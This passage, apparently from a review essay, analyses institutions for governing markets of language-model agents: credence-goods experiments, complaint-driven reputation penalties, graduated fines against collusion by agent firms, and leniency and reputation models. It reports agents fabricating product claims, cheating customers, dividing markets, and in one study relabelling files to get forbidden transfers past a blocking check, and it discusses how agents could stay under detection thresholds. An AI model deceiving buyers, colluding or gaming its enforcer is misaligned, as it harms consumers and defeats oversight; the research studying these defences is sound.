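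| No institution: humans | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 14.3 |
| No institution: no objective | 77% | 100% | 4.66 | 14.6 |
| No institution: self-interested | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 15.2 |
| No institution: fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.37 | 22.2 |
| No institution: combined payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.43 | 21.7 |
| Verifiability: humans | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 16.6 |
| Verifiability: no objective | 99% | 100% | 2.70 | 8.0 |
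| Verifiability: self-interested | 89% | 97% | 2.67 | 9.9 |
| Verifiability: fairness | 94% | 0% | 5.80 | 19.6 |
| Verifiability: combined payoff | 100% | 3% | 4.27 | 23.5 |

Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability is at best neutral for these agents and that it lowers total income when the experts have no concern for others. The fraud rates support the first claim, but the second is doubtful. Experts with no objective undertreated nearly every big problem under both sets of rules, so about half of their customers should have had their problems solved in each case. The reported payoffs and prices imply that 63% did with no institution and 40% did under verifiability. The cheap treatment solves only small problems, so more customers must have had small problems by chance in the markets with no institution. If half of the problems had been small in both cases, total income would have been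 slightly higher under verifiability, at about 11.9 compared with 10.7 with no institution.

With no institution, letting consumers recognise experts lowered total income when the experts were self-interested and raised it when they had no objective. The same accident seems to explain most of this puzzling difference. Recognition did make the experts with no objective somewhat more honest, reducing undertreatment from nearly 100% to 87%, but self-interested experts undertreated every big problem with or without recognition.

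### Comparison with people

Human experts cheated often but not always, whereas one sentence in the prompt took GPT-5.1 experts from nearly always undertreating to almost never doing so. The agents' markets were also more concentrated. An expert with any customers served about three of the four consumers on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets. The agents' prices were mostly lower, which left more of the gains to consumers. With no institution, humans and agents with no objective had about the same total income, but the human figure includes payments of 1.6 to experts without customers, which the agents did not get.

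According to Erlei and Meub, verifiability consistently and strongly improves efficiency among people. That fits the markets in their comparison, where consumers could choose between experts. Efficiency there, measured as the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, was 13% without verifiability and 34% with it. But in markets where each consumer faced a single expert, efficiency was 18% without verifiability and 16% with it. Dulleck and colleagues call the effect of verifiability "at best a minor" one. People did not follow the theory closely either, since only about 4% of the prices in the single-expert markets with verifiability earned the same profit on both treatments.

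Liability worked for both humans and AI agents. In the single-expert human markets, it raised the share of consumers who traded from 45% to 82% and efficiency from 18% to 84%. In the one-shot markets with liability, all of the GPT-5.1 consumers bought, and experts without concern for others could cheat them only by overcharging.

In both experiments, the software removed the option of leaving a big problem unsolved, which is regimentation rather than a penalty. The results show how well a market does when undertreatment is impossible. They do not show what experts would do if they could undertreat and risk paying damages, because nobody in these markets had to complain, prove anything or collect money. Dulleck and colleagues recommend legal liability clauses based on their results, but a clause has the same effect only if somebody can enforce it, and Erlei and Meub acknowledge that fraud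 by experts is often impossible to prove. Whether a court would hold an agent's principal responsible is a separate question.

Since the prompt determined so much of the agents' conduct, an enforcer might do better to verify the prompt than the treatment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested a similar idea in one-shot markets with human consumers. Human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and, in some markets, choose its objective. When consumers could see the objective, experts who chose a model whose objective included the total gains won customers from experts who used self-interested models or made their own decisions. These markets were very efficient even without any institution, but the efficiency gains disappeared when the objective was hidden.

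In that experiment the disclosure was always true, because the researchers ran the models. On a real platform a seller could publish one prompt and run another. Erlei notes that disclosure may need some regulation to be credible. The platform would have to check which prompt the agent is running, for example by hosting the agent. That may be easier than checking whether each patient needed her treatment.

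### A penalty based on complaints

Many platforms can verify neither the outcome nor the prompt. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues simulated, for example, the platform had access only to complaints. The products and their true attributes came from real brand catalogues, and buyers preferred listings with more attractive attributes.

Instructions did not solve the problem. Sellers told to list only attributes that their product had still fabricated at rates of 63–80% when they were also under pressure to beat their competitors. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, and only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty reduced lying substantially, in just two of the four models. However, these figures partly reflect conflicting instructions, which would have left even an honest seller to decide which one its principal meant. In one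 version of the competitive prompt, the seller's only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and in another, the seller was told to ignore generic disclaimers.

The complaints themselves are noisy. Let H be the share of buyers whom a seller misleads, d the chance that a misled buyer complains, and q the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The expected complaint rate is

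D = dH + q(1 − H).

An honest seller, with H = 0, still has a complaint rate of q, which is 5% in the main simulation. Yang and colleagues' penalty, called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), lowers the seller's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity. The tolerance band τ is about 7.5%, so the platform ignores complaint rates up to one and a half times the normal rate of mistakes. Reputation recovers a little each round, and a seller with a low reputation reaches fewer buyers.

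The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty steeper for sellers with a good reputation. Buyers trust these sellers and are less likely to question a claim and complain when misled, so a flat penalty would in effect punish them less for the same amount of lying. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which assumes that misled customers of a top-rated seller complain 4.6 times less often than those of a seller with no reputation. At a complaint rate of 10%, the excess over the band is 2.5 percentage points, so a seller with r = 0 loses 0.025c in reputation and a seller with r = 1 loses 0.115c.

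Yang and colleagues compared policies by adding the share of buyers misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost because of mistaken complaints. They counted a lower sum as higher welfare. CARP had the lowest sum with all four models. Honest sellers lost no sales under CARP, 4% under three established methods of scoring or monitoring sellers, and 11% under CARP without the tolerance band.

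CARP had an advantage in this comparison because its band and slope came from the same model of complaints that generated the data, whereas a real platform would have to guess both.

### Who would install the reflection prompt

Yang and colleagues call the note that made sellers respond to the penalty SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction). As worded in the paper's appendix, the note is more direct than a reminder, because it tells the seller that whatever it changed in its last listing is hurting it and that it should reverse the change. The version with memory stays in the prompt for the remaining rounds and warns that bringing the change back will reduce sales again.

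The note doesn't mention honesty or false claims. But a seller that follows it will delete its own latest additions, and most of what these sellers added was false. This is another reason to doubt that self-interest explains the whole improvement.

In the simulation, the researchers wrote the sellers' prompts, but a platform open to outside agents does not. It could send the same text with the penalty notice, but the agent may never see the notice, and a cautious developer will build the agent to ignore instructions from outsiders. The agent's principal could add the text instead, but will leave it out if lying is still profitable. If the penalty outweighs the gains from lying, the principal has good reason to add the text, and might simply order the agent to stop lying. The platform can therefore expect sellers to have something like SPARC only where the penalty already meets the deterrence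 condition for their principals. The text then solves the narrower problem of an agent that does not connect its lost sales with its own claims.

A reputation penalty gives buyers some protection even if the agent never changes its behavior, because fewer buyers reach a seller with a low score. The welfare comparison does not measure the size of this protection, since every seller in it carried the note.

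### When complaints are enough

A calculating seller would lie just enough to stay inside the tolerance band. Let m be the margin by which the band exceeds the normal rate of mistakes, so that τ = (1 + m)q. Setting D equal to τ gives the largest share of buyers that the seller can mislead without a penalty:

H* = mq/(d − q).

With q = 5% and m = 0.5, H* is 10% if 30% of misled buyers complain and 50% if 10% complain. If only 7.5% complain, the seller can mislead everyone. A platform can therefore do without checking products if misled buyers complain much more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues also told language-model sellers about the band and instructed them to exploit it. The sellers fabricated too often, at rates of 47–77%, and lost their reputation. A more capable model, or a principal who calculated the limit, could probably stay within the band.

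This condition excludes many credence goods. Yang and colleagues use the term "credence properties" for the product attributes in their market, but a buyer finds out that a jacket is not "fully waterproof" the first time it rains. A buyer of food falsely labelled "organic" may never find out. For that claim, d is no higher than q, and no choice of band or slope will separate honest sellers from liars. The platform has to raise d another way, such as by testing a random sample of items or paying people to challenge claims that sellers have backed with a deposit.

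Sellers also need enough sales for the mistakes to average out. If each satisfied buyer has a 5% chance of complaining, an honest seller with 20 sales has about a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints, which puts it over the 7.5% band. The chance of going over falls to about 13% with 100 sales and almost zero with 1,000. A wider band would protect small sellers, but it would let every seller lie more.

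The rate of mistaken complaints must also depend little on who the seller is. Fragile goods probably attract more mistaken complaints than sturdy ones, and a rival can file false complaints on purpose. Either would push an honest seller over a band the platform set for the average seller. Complaints also have to stay attached to the seller, and they won't if the seller can return under a new name.

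Finally, the platform has to know roughly what q and d are. Yang and colleagues propose estimating q from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. This assumption may not hold in a market where most added claims are false, and the estimate would then be too high and the band too generous. The platform cannot learn how d falls with reputation from complaints alone, because it cannot tell how many misled buyers kept quiet. Yang and colleagues therefore assume how d falls and leave estimating it from audits to future work. A platform would have to audit some sales to set the penalty, even if it could then apply the penalty from complaints alone.

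## Graduated fines and exclusion by a central enforcer

Audits cost much less when everything the rule covers is already public, because the enforcer doesn't have to inspect goods or question buyers. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, everyone can see how much the two language-model firms produce of each of two goods, along with the prices and market shares. Nobody can mislead the enforcer about what the firms produced, but it can still be wrong about why they produced it.

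### The market

The market follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. In the version that Lin and colleagues used, the price of each good is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the two firms' combined output of that good. A firm can make at most 100 units a round. One firm makes good A for $40 a unit and good B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

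If each firm picks its most profitable quantities given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both prices are then $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This is the Nash equilibrium, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use as their competitive benchmark. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round. The firms in the experiment could not send each other messages, but they saw the market's history and kept private notes from round to round.

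### The governance graph

Each run with enforcement starts with a published file, the manifest, which contains every rule the institution will apply. Its core is the governance graph, a table of the states a firm can be in (active, warning, fined, credited or suspended) and the permitted moves between them.

1. The market produces public data: quantities, prices and market shares.
2. A detector, called the Oracle, applies fixed tests to the data without using a language model. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms whose outputs stay unusually alike for several rounds, a good that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one good. If the tests find enough evidence, it opens a case.
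3. The manifest's decision rules match the case and the firm's current state to one of the permitted moves.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph contains the move and that any waiting period has ended. It then issues the warning, fine or suspension. It cannot impose a penalty that the manifest does not list.
5. The Controller adds the move to a permanent log, along with the evidence and a fingerprint of the manifest, so that an auditor can replay the decision.

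Each firm's prompt also includes a notice of its own status and its rival's. The Controller changes the quantities a firm has chosen only during a suspension.

### From warning to suspension and back

Suppose a firm has divided the market with its rival and earns $1,800 a round. The first time the detector opens a case, the firm gets a warning, which costs nothing. In one run of the experiment, a firm was under review in round 5, and the warning was due to lapse in round 11.

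If the firm carries on, the fines described earlier begin. The first is $630 (35% of its profit for the round), and further violations raise the fine to $1,350 (75%) and then $1,800 (100%). The $200 minimum only matters to a firm earning less than about $571 a round. The last step is suspension for a fixed period, during which the firm produces nothing. A five-round suspension would cost this firm $9,000 in profit. The Controller suspends a firm only after a long enough unbroken run of coordination.

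Warnings and suspensions lapse with time. A fined firm has to spread its output more evenly across the goods. If it recovers for two rounds in a row, it earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. After a short "rehabilitated" period, it is active again. It gets no relief while the market is too concentrated, which with two firms means one supplies more than about 77% of a good.

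The fines are weaker than their high rates suggest. A fine that takes 75% of a firm's profit, whatever it produces that round, does not change which quantities are most profitable. It changes the firm's behavior only because the firm can leave the fined state by spreading its output. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) makes a similar point using a 2005 model by economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone do not lower the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

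Suspension has a drawback in a market with two sellers, because it leaves buyers with only one. At the prices and costs above, the remaining firm would do best by charging about $72.50 for one good and $77.50 for the other, more than the two firms would charge if they divided the market. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest a milder first stage of exclusion, in which the agent can trade only with a limited set of partners and under closer scrutiny. If it didn't improve, it would be removed temporarily and then banned permanently.

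### What the experiment found

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two measures to score each run for signs that the firms had divided the market. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 when two firms split it equally and 1 when one firm has it all. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the goods, from 0 for an even division to 1 for a firm that makes only one good. They expressed each measure as a proportional excess over its Nash value, the competitive benchmark, so an excess of 0.5 means 50% above that benchmark. They assigned each run to the highest tier whose conditions it met.

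| Tier | Specialisation excess | Concentration excess | Or both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | zero or below | zero or below | (both required) |
| 1, mild | above zero | above zero | |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 | above 0.15 | |
| 3, strong | above 0.75 | above 0.50 | above 0.50 and 0.30 |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 | above 0.80 | above 1.00 and 0.50 |

With the costs given earlier, a firm at the Nash equilibrium puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper good. A run counts as severe once either firm puts more than about 84% into one good.

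The experiment used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
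| Mean total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. A two-sided test that treats each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.031, the smallest value it can produce with six pairs. The effect on the score is therefore fairly well supported for these models.

The written prohibition had a small effect on average, but some models changed more. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

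The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. It imposed nearly five fines per run on average, but would have imposed few if the threat alone had deterred the firms and the detector had rarely made mistakes. Either firms kept breaking the rule after being warned, and changed course only later, or the detector flagged many firms that were competing. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

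### Whether the score measures collusion

The detector and the outcome score both use concentration and specialisation. The notices also told firms to diversify, which lowers the score. So the experiment shows that the institution could change the quantities it monitored, but this benefits buyers only if those quantities track the harm done to them.

The formula for prices makes it possible to check this. The table compares four ways in which the two firms could behave.

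| Each firm's output (cheaper good / other good) | Price of each good | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 (most profitable division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 30 / 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

The firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled near the 80/5 pattern. This pattern counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less and firms earn no more than they would under competition. In the 30/30 pattern, both firms hold back output and charge the same price as a cartel that has divided the market, but the score is zero. The detector's test for outputs that stay alike might catch this pattern, but a firm that follows the advice to diversify could also trigger it.

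The reported profits do not show whether the firms without a rule were overcharging. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.6 for these firms, but the figure appears to compare the profit of a whole run with the Nash profit of a single round. The total of $79,829 equals the Nash profit of about 27.6 rounds. The paper does not give the length of the runs, and if they lasted 28 rounds or more, these firms earned less per round than competing firms would have. Profits were lower under enforcement, but this could be due to lower prices, the fines, or production moving to the firm with higher costs.

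*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests language-model firms for the enforcement that defines collusion, instead of screening market outcomes. In Cournot's market, that would mean forcing one firm to expand into its rival's good and seeing whether the rival retaliates. A firm that specialises only because its costs are lower has no reason to retaliate. This test would be a useful addition to the tiers because it could distinguish a cartel from an efficient division of labour.

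### Separating the penalty from the notice

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement over the written prohibition to the enforced consequences, but the two conditions differed in more than the penalty. The written prohibition was a fixed text that banned collusion, and banned specialising in one good while leaving others to competitors. It also included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, which firms may have taken as encouragement to do what was banned. The notices under enforcement changed from round to round and included a list of what the institution was monitoring, advice to diversify, a count of the firm's rounds of good conduct and its rival's status. Any of these could have changed the firms' output without a fine.

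Other experiments suggest that wording can have large effects. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a signal that a computer system was off limits, with no penalty for ignoring it. Of the agents that received the signal, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew in 55–75% of cases. An open-weights Llama model mostly failed to engage with the signal. In a much smaller test, Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, found that two Gemini firms in a Cournot market divided it completely within two rounds when their prompts used the language of efficiency. When the prompts were about beating the competitor, the firms had only partly specialised after five rounds. This second result is weak evidence because the test ran only ten rounds with each prompt.

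A written rule can even eliminate violations. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested agents that had to find a specialist to work on a confidential file. The best-paid option was to send the file to another organisation, which the rule allowed only with approval. Agents broke the rule in 46 of 384 runs when they were not told about it, in 27 when they had a short version, and in none when they had a detailed version. The detailed version said what to do instead and that relabelling or summarising the file did not lift the restriction.

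A written rule may have worked so much better there than in the Cournot market because agents had less to gain by breaking it. Sending the file without approval was worth 10 points and getting approval first was worth 9, so an agent gave up at most one point by complying. A Cournot firm that stops dividing the market gives up about $356 a round, a fifth of its profit. In Ostrom's model, a small δ was enough to outweigh the gain from sending the file without approval, but not the gain from dividing the market.

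There is less evidence about penalties on their own. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms set prices and received a penalty for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. These algorithms cannot read, so the penalty itself must have caused the change. However, they learn from rewards over many rounds in a way that a prompted language model does not.

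Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where language-model firms set prices and another language model, the "Warden", fined them. The Warden generally had a minor effect on collusion, and under some prompts it did not help. Its fines were only a few percent of profits, compared with 35–100% of a round's profit in the Cournot experiment, so the result could mean that fines do not work on these agents or that these fines were too small.

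To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers would need to compare the full institution with one that sends the same notices, with the same monitoring, status updates and advice, but neither mentions nor imposes any penalty. If firms under the full institution still colluded less, the penalty would be the reason. A third version could threaten fines without collecting them, to test whether the money matters or only the threat. One notice from the experiment suggests that this is worth testing. In round 25, a GPT-5 Mini firm received a notice that it was paying a penalty of 100% of its profits, but the same notice listed its most recent penalty as one from round 11. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominent the fines were while choosing their settings, but they do not report the results.

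*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) studies games in which three agents must jointly fund a target, and one is eliminated if they fall short. In one-shot games between GPT-5.1 agents, naming the poorest agent as the one at risk, instead of leaving it anonymous, raised its elimination rate from 22% to 81%. The payoffs were identical, so only the wording can explain the change.

The Cournot results also come from a narrow setting, with only two firms that could not exchange messages. With more firms, it may be harder to divide the market but also harder to tell who is taking part. If firms could communicate, they might agree to stay just under the detector's thresholds, which they could infer from the notices. Publishing detailed market data helps the detector spot a divided market, but it also lets each firm check that its rival is respecting the division. Idowu and colleagues suggest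 giving agents delayed or aggregated data for this reason. The enforcer could still use the full data.

### Why start with a warning

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In the institutions that lasted, the first penalty was usually small and later ones were larger, depending on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. The monitors were users or were accountable to the users.

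Starting with a warning makes sense when the enforcer's mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose the detector flags a cheating firm in 25% of rounds and an honest firm in 5%. The first flag brings a warning that lasts six rounds, and a second flag in that time brings a fine. About 82% of warned cheats will get a second flag, compared with 26% of warned honest firms, so most honest firms that are wrongly flagged avoid a fine.

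Graduated fines do not protect an honest firm when the same feature of the firm misleads the detector every time. A firm that specialises because its costs are lower will look just as suspicious after a warning as before, so it will move up the scale to the highest fines, even though each step seems proportionate.

The first violation also costs nothing, because it brings only a warning. A firm could divide the market until it gets a warning, compete until the warning lapses, and then start again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention such "zero-cost cycles" as a loophole to test for. The institution could close it by keeping lapsed warnings on record, so that the next violation leads directly to a fine. But a firm that can return under a new name would still get a new warning each time.

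### Appeals and changes to the rules

Anyone comparing the published manifest with the permanent log would notice if the Controller fined a firm at a rate that was not in the manifest. The log shows that a specialised firm met the published conditions for a fine, but it cannot show that the firm was colluding.

The governance graph offers no way to contest a case. A firm can return to good standing only by waiting or changing its output, even if the original finding was wrong. A firm with a cost advantage would need to show its costs to a reviewer who could cancel the case and refund the fine. Ostrom found that lasting institutions gave users quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The graph could include an "under appeal" state in which the platform holds the fine until someone outside its enforcement team has reviewed the evidence. Guilty firms would appeal too, so the platform might charge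 a fee that it returns to firms that win.

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a broader case for such features in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They argue that agents that behave well individually can still cause harm together, so researchers should test models within institutions. They distinguish the sanction itself from what makes it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. They warn of punishment cascades and failures of repair, and do not call for more punishment. The Cournot institution does fairly well on proportionality and reversibility. Its notices specify what the firm should change, but the firm cannot appeal, so the institution's legitimacy depends on the detector being right.

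Abdullah X's experiment gives some evidence that reversibility need not reduce safety much. In one version, a program blocked forbidden transfers but let the agent try something else. It blocked at least one transfer in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task without breaking the rule.

Rules also need to change as agents find ways around them. Changes to the manifest are easy to see because each new version has a different fingerprint, but someone must have the authority to make them. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) includes accountable authority, criticism and correction, and adaptation among its seven principles. Idowu and colleagues point out that rules may have to adjust automatically to keep up with agents, which raises the question of who is accountable for changes that no human has reviewed.

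Ostrom argued that most of the people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. This works for a shared pasture because the herders themselves suffer if the grass runs out. In a market, firms gain from collusion at buyers' expense, so firms that could vote on the rules would probably relax them. Buyers, or a regulator acting for them, need a say too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise argue that even if AI systems eventually design and run these institutions, humans should have a say in the institutions' values for as long as humans bear the consequences.

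### An enforcer with interests of its own

A platform may earn more when agents break its rules. If it takes a 10% commission, a mislabelled item that sells for 100 instead of 60 earns it 10 instead of 6. Its incentive to stop false listings then depends on how many buyers it would lose over time by allowing them.

The same commission would give the platform a reason to fight the cartel in the Cournot market. When the firms move from the Nash equilibrium to the most profitable division, total sales of each good fall from about $4,644 to $4,200 a round, which reduces the commission. A platform that kept the fines might set its thresholds too low, because each first fine would bring in $630, more than a 5% commission on a round's sales of both goods. Paying the fines to the overcharged buyers would remove that incentive.

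As a more general safeguard, Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation. For instance, the team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and outsiders should review both. They also suggest replacing or rotating overseers, as human regulators rotate staff to stop them from adopting the views of the industry they regulate.

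Agents may also try to influence the enforcer. In one of Abdullah X's conditions, the blocking program checked each transfer against the file's current label, which agents could change. It let through 22 forbidden transfers, 18 of them from DeepSeek V3.2, which had not been told to look for loopholes. A program that checked the file's original permission let no forbidden transfers through. In other institutions too, the agents under supervision should not be able to edit the records the enforcer relies on.

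A language model acting as enforcer adds further risks, since other agents might persuade it or collude with it. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) places language models in government roles under three systems of authority and oversight, and suggests that their failures may depend more on the institution than on the model. The Oracle avoids the problem of persuasion because it only applies fixed tests to numbers, but whoever sets those tests can still favour one firm, and firms can learn to pass them.

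### Leniency for the first to confess

An enforcer that cannot see an agreement may be able to get one of the parties to reveal it. Competition authorities do this by offering immunity or a reduced fine to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

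Suppose two sellers have a secret agreement that is worth 30 to each if it continues. The platform has a 10% chance of discovering it, and would then fine each of them 100. A seller that stays silent expects 30 − 10 = 20 if its partner also stays silent. Under a leniency rule, a seller that confesses first pays nothing but loses the agreement, and its partner pays 100. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50. A seller therefore does better by confessing if it thinks its partner is more than about 29% likely to confess. Without leniency, a seller that confessed would be fined 100, so it would have no reason to confess.

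Two sellers that trust each other completely would still stay silent. The platform could break their agreement by adding a reward of more than 20, since each would then earn more by confessing, whatever the other did. But as Idowu and colleagues also note, agents could exploit rewards by colluding and taking turns to confess. The pair would lose money this way only if the fine on the second seller exceeded the reward plus everything the two gained together before the confession.

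Even if a firm is immune from fines, its former partners may cut their prices to punish it. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to address this for pricing algorithms. The authority guarantees the income of the first firm to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. In theory, every firm then wants to defect first, so prices return to competitive levels at once and the authority never has to pay.

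Leniency would have added little in the Cournot experiment, because the firms made no explicit agreement and the data were already public. An agent that ended up dividing a market by responding to prices may have nothing to confess. Leniency is more promising where agents exchange private messages or share memory, since one agent can hand over records the platform could not otherwise get. The platform would still have to verify the records, because a competitor might invent evidence, and checking is easier if the messages passed through the platform's own systems.

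Idowu and colleagues also propose dedicated whistleblower agents that watch the market without trading in it and earn a reward for finding collusion. These agents would have no cartel profits to lose and no partners to fear. They would lack inside knowledge of any secret agreement, but their reports could help the platform decide where to audit. The paper tests none of these proposals, so it is unknown whether a language-model agent would confess when the incentives favour it. The agent's principal may also have told it never to confess.

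## Reputation, deposits and third-party mediation

In the Cournot experiment, the Controller could deduct a fine from a firm's profits or stop the firm from producing. A registry that agents consult before dealing with strangers may only be able to keep records and answer questions about those records, but under some conditions that is enough to sustain honest trade.

### The law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model trade among medieval merchants in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. Private judges settled disputes under a shared commercial code, the law merchant, but could not seize the property of someone who had already gone home.

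In the model, traders are paired each round and never meet the same partner twice. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 1 + g, and the partner makes a loss. If later partners hear nothing of a trader's past conduct, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who also keeps the record. A round then goes as follows.

1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgements.
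2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated trader can complain at a cost of C, but only if it asked about its partner first.
4. The judge finds out what happened and, if the complaint is true, awards the victim a sum J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. The judge cannot force it to, but records any judgement it leaves unpaid.

Traders deal honestly only with people who have no unpaid judgements and who have checked their trading partner's record. Checking a stranger's past mostly benefits other people, because it deters cheating, so each trader would prefer to leave it to others, which would undermine the record. But a trader who skips the check loses both the right to complain and the chance of an honest trade. The fees for checking also pay the judge.

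### How large a judgement can be

Paying a judgement may cost the cheat more than the victim receives, since moving assets between distant towns uses up part of their value. Let F be the cost to the cheat. Honest trade is an equilibrium if J and F meet three conditions:

- F ≥ g. Otherwise it would be profitable to cheat and then pay.
- J ≥ C. Otherwise victims would not bother to complain, and the record would stay empty.
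- F ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). Otherwise the cheat would do better to leave the judgement unpaid and give up all later trade.

In the paper's most demanding numerical example, a cheat earns 7 instead of 1, so g = 6. A query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. With δ = 0.9, later trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6, so a judgement that costs the cheat 6 and delivers 3 to the victim just meets all three conditions. If δ drops to 0.8, later trade is worth only 2.67, so the cheat will not pay, and victims who foresee this do not complain.

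The upper limit on F is the earlier exclusion formula, with detection certain and honest trade worth 1 − Q a round. A judge without coercive power can therefore never impose a larger penalty than exclusion. The judgement is still useful because, unlike exclusion alone, it gives the victim a reason to report and lets a cheat who pays go back to honest trade.

For software agents, a query could cost almost nothing. With Q = 0, later trade in the example would be worth 9 instead of 6. But an agent that does one job and disappears has a δ near zero, so a low query cost doesn't help. The model also assumes that the judge can establish the truth and that a cheat can't come back under a new name.

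### A judge who can be bought

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgement against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. In their equilibrium, traders expect that anyone who pays once will face a new demand every round, so they refuse and sit out the current round. The judge then loses the query fee and receives no bribe, so he has no reason to make the threat.

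Refusing costs the trader a round of honest trade, so this works only if the gain from cheating is somewhat smaller:

g ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) − (1 − Q).

In the example, the right-hand side is 5.33, which is less than 6, so the threat can succeed. A trader who pays the bribe, cheats its partner and never trades honestly again gets 6.67 minus the bribe. Refusing and carrying on is worth 6, so the trader would pay up to 0.67. The paper's other two numerical examples fail in the same way, because all three are exactly at the limit of the original conditions. A slightly higher δ, about 0.91 in this case, would be enough for traders to refuse.

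The paper leaves open a harder case, in which a guilty trader pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgement. Both of them gain, and the next victim doesn't know that a judgement was hidden. Similarly, a seller on a platform might pay to have bad ratings removed. Refusing to pay bribes cannot protect anyone here. It would help more if victims kept signed copies of their judgements, or if a second registry held the same record, because a deletion would then be visible.

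The history behind the model is in dispute. Milgrom and colleagues based it partly on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. But *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. This removes the best-known example of the system working on its own, but does not affect the mathematics.

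### Late ratings, last frauds and false reviews

Most online marketplaces collect buyer ratings instead of judgements. Ratings take little effort to collect because nobody investigates them, but they are easier to evade than the judge's record, which in the model is always accurate and up to date.

Delay is one weakness. Suppose a rating becomes visible τ rounds after the sale, and buyers then abandon a seller who has cheated. Until then, the seller can cheat in every round. Cheating is unprofitable only if

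g ≤ δ^τ v/(1 − δ^τ),

where v is again the value of honest trade per round. With τ = 1 this is the exclusion formula with certain detection. With v = 5 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 45 when ratings appear after one round, 13.5 after three and 9.5 after four. A gain of 10 per round is therefore enough to make cheating worthwhile once ratings take four rounds to appear, even if every cheated buyer leaves a bad one.

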